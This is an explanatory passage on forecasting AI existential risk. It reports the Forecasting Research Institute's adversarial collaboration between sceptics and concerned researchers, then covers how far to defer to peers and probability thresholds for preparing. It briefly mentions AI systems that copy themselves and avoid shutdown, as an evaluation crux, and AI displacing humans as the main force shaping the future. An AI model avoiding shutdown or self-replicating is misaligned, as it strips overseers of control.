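The Forecasting Research Institute tested the whole procedure in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their own. In April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people to discuss whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

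Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues chose two groups of eleven for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all given AI-caused extinction less than a 1% chance in the persuasion tournament. The "concerned" group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to say more than 10%. To find this second group, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

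The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers together came up with about 250 cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and four into questions for about an hour's work each.

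The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that participants' forecasts hardly changed. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the way policymakers had begun to respond to AI, which they could have learned about from the news.

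The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find by 2030 that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. By comparison, the generators at the campus would close almost half of the gap between the two forecasters.

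Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups also largely agreed about capability. In both, the median forecast was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about the consequences. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. These dates are four centuries apart, so hardly anything that happens before 2030 could settle the disagreement.

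Both groups also had an outside view. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. This is the reference class problem again, and forecasters can't learn which class AI belongs in by practising more.

In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader suggested that the concerned group relied on long chains of reasoning because it was predicting a break with history. Another agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably wrong too. I think this is a fair but limited reason for the concerned group to lower its confidence, because those records mostly cover political questions up to two years ahead, and superforecasters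 have since been the slower group to recognise progress in AI.

Results from 22 people chosen because they disagreed can't establish how often such a project succeeds. Scientists who have collaborated with their opponents report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures rely on memory, though, and many of these scientists could run an experiment on the question that divided them.

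### How far to defer to a peer

If the colleague is as well informed as the forecaster and has an equally good record, the forecaster has no obvious reason to prefer her own number just because it is hers. A theorem lends this some support. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same prior beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities and rationality must end up with the same probability.

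The paper adds that real people rarely meet these conditions, because their prior beliefs differ and honest probabilities are hard to share. The sceptics and the concerned group began from different assumptions about how the world changes, so the theorem does not imply that either group was irrational.

A practical rule is to exchange evidence first, then average the forecasts if they still differ. If the two forecasters have shared all they know about the permit offices, averaging 25% and 60% gives his conditions a 42.5% chance and the campus a 45.5% chance. She should move less than halfway toward his estimate if his record is worse than hers, or if he has overlooked something she can name.

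When two groups' forecasts are far apart, giving them equal weight can produce very different results depending on how they are averaged. The midpoint between the final medians of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7%.

People seem to give extra weight to the views of those who already think like them. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the likelier reason is that a trusted peer's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence. Updating on that signal is sensible as long as the peers don't all wait for one another.

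### When the probability changes the decision

Many disagreements don't need settling, because both sides would do the same thing. Suppose a customer has to get its staff and servers ready before the campus opens. Preparing for 1 January 2029 costs *C*, and the customer loses *L* if the campus opens on time and it isn't ready. If *p* is the chance of an on-time opening, preparing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or

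*p* > *C*/*L*

If an event would cause a $100 million loss and preparing for it costs $10 million, preparing is worthwhile above a probability threshold of 10%, so a forecaster at 20% and one at 35% would both prepare. If preparing costs $25 million, the threshold is 25%, and only the forecaster at 35% would prepare. This rule assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, each threshold would double.

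The threshold also shows what the indicator is worth. With a cost of $25 million, a customer who believes the 35% can prepare now, or wait for month 12 and prepare only if the power agreement and generators have appeared. The expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, is

0.325 × 25 + 0.675 × 17.4 ≈ 20

Waiting therefore saves about $5 million, as long as the customer can still prepare in time at the same price. If preparing costs $10 million, the indicator has no value for this decision, because even the pessimistic forecast of 17% is above the threshold.

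Governments preparing for advanced AI can't estimate these numbers with any confidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that they should plan across several scenarios anyway, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They favour investments that pay off whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050, such as officials who can evaluate AI systems. These investments recover much of their cost in every scenario, so their threshold under the rule is low. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects are visible, but agencies need years to build the programmes to deliver it.

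They recognise that this reasoning can justify almost any expense if the possible loss is large enough. Spending $1 billion to prevent a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.01%, and even the median sceptic puts it at 0.12%. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration similarly said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance. But a thousand other programmes might also pass that test, and a government can't pay for all of them.

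The downsides are also easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions that never happened. If the shortest timelines are right, many of the institutions they recommend would not be ready in time, so preparing would prevent less of the loss. A planner who has listed every plausible scenario still has to divide a limited budget among them, which is hard to do well without some idea of how likely each one is.
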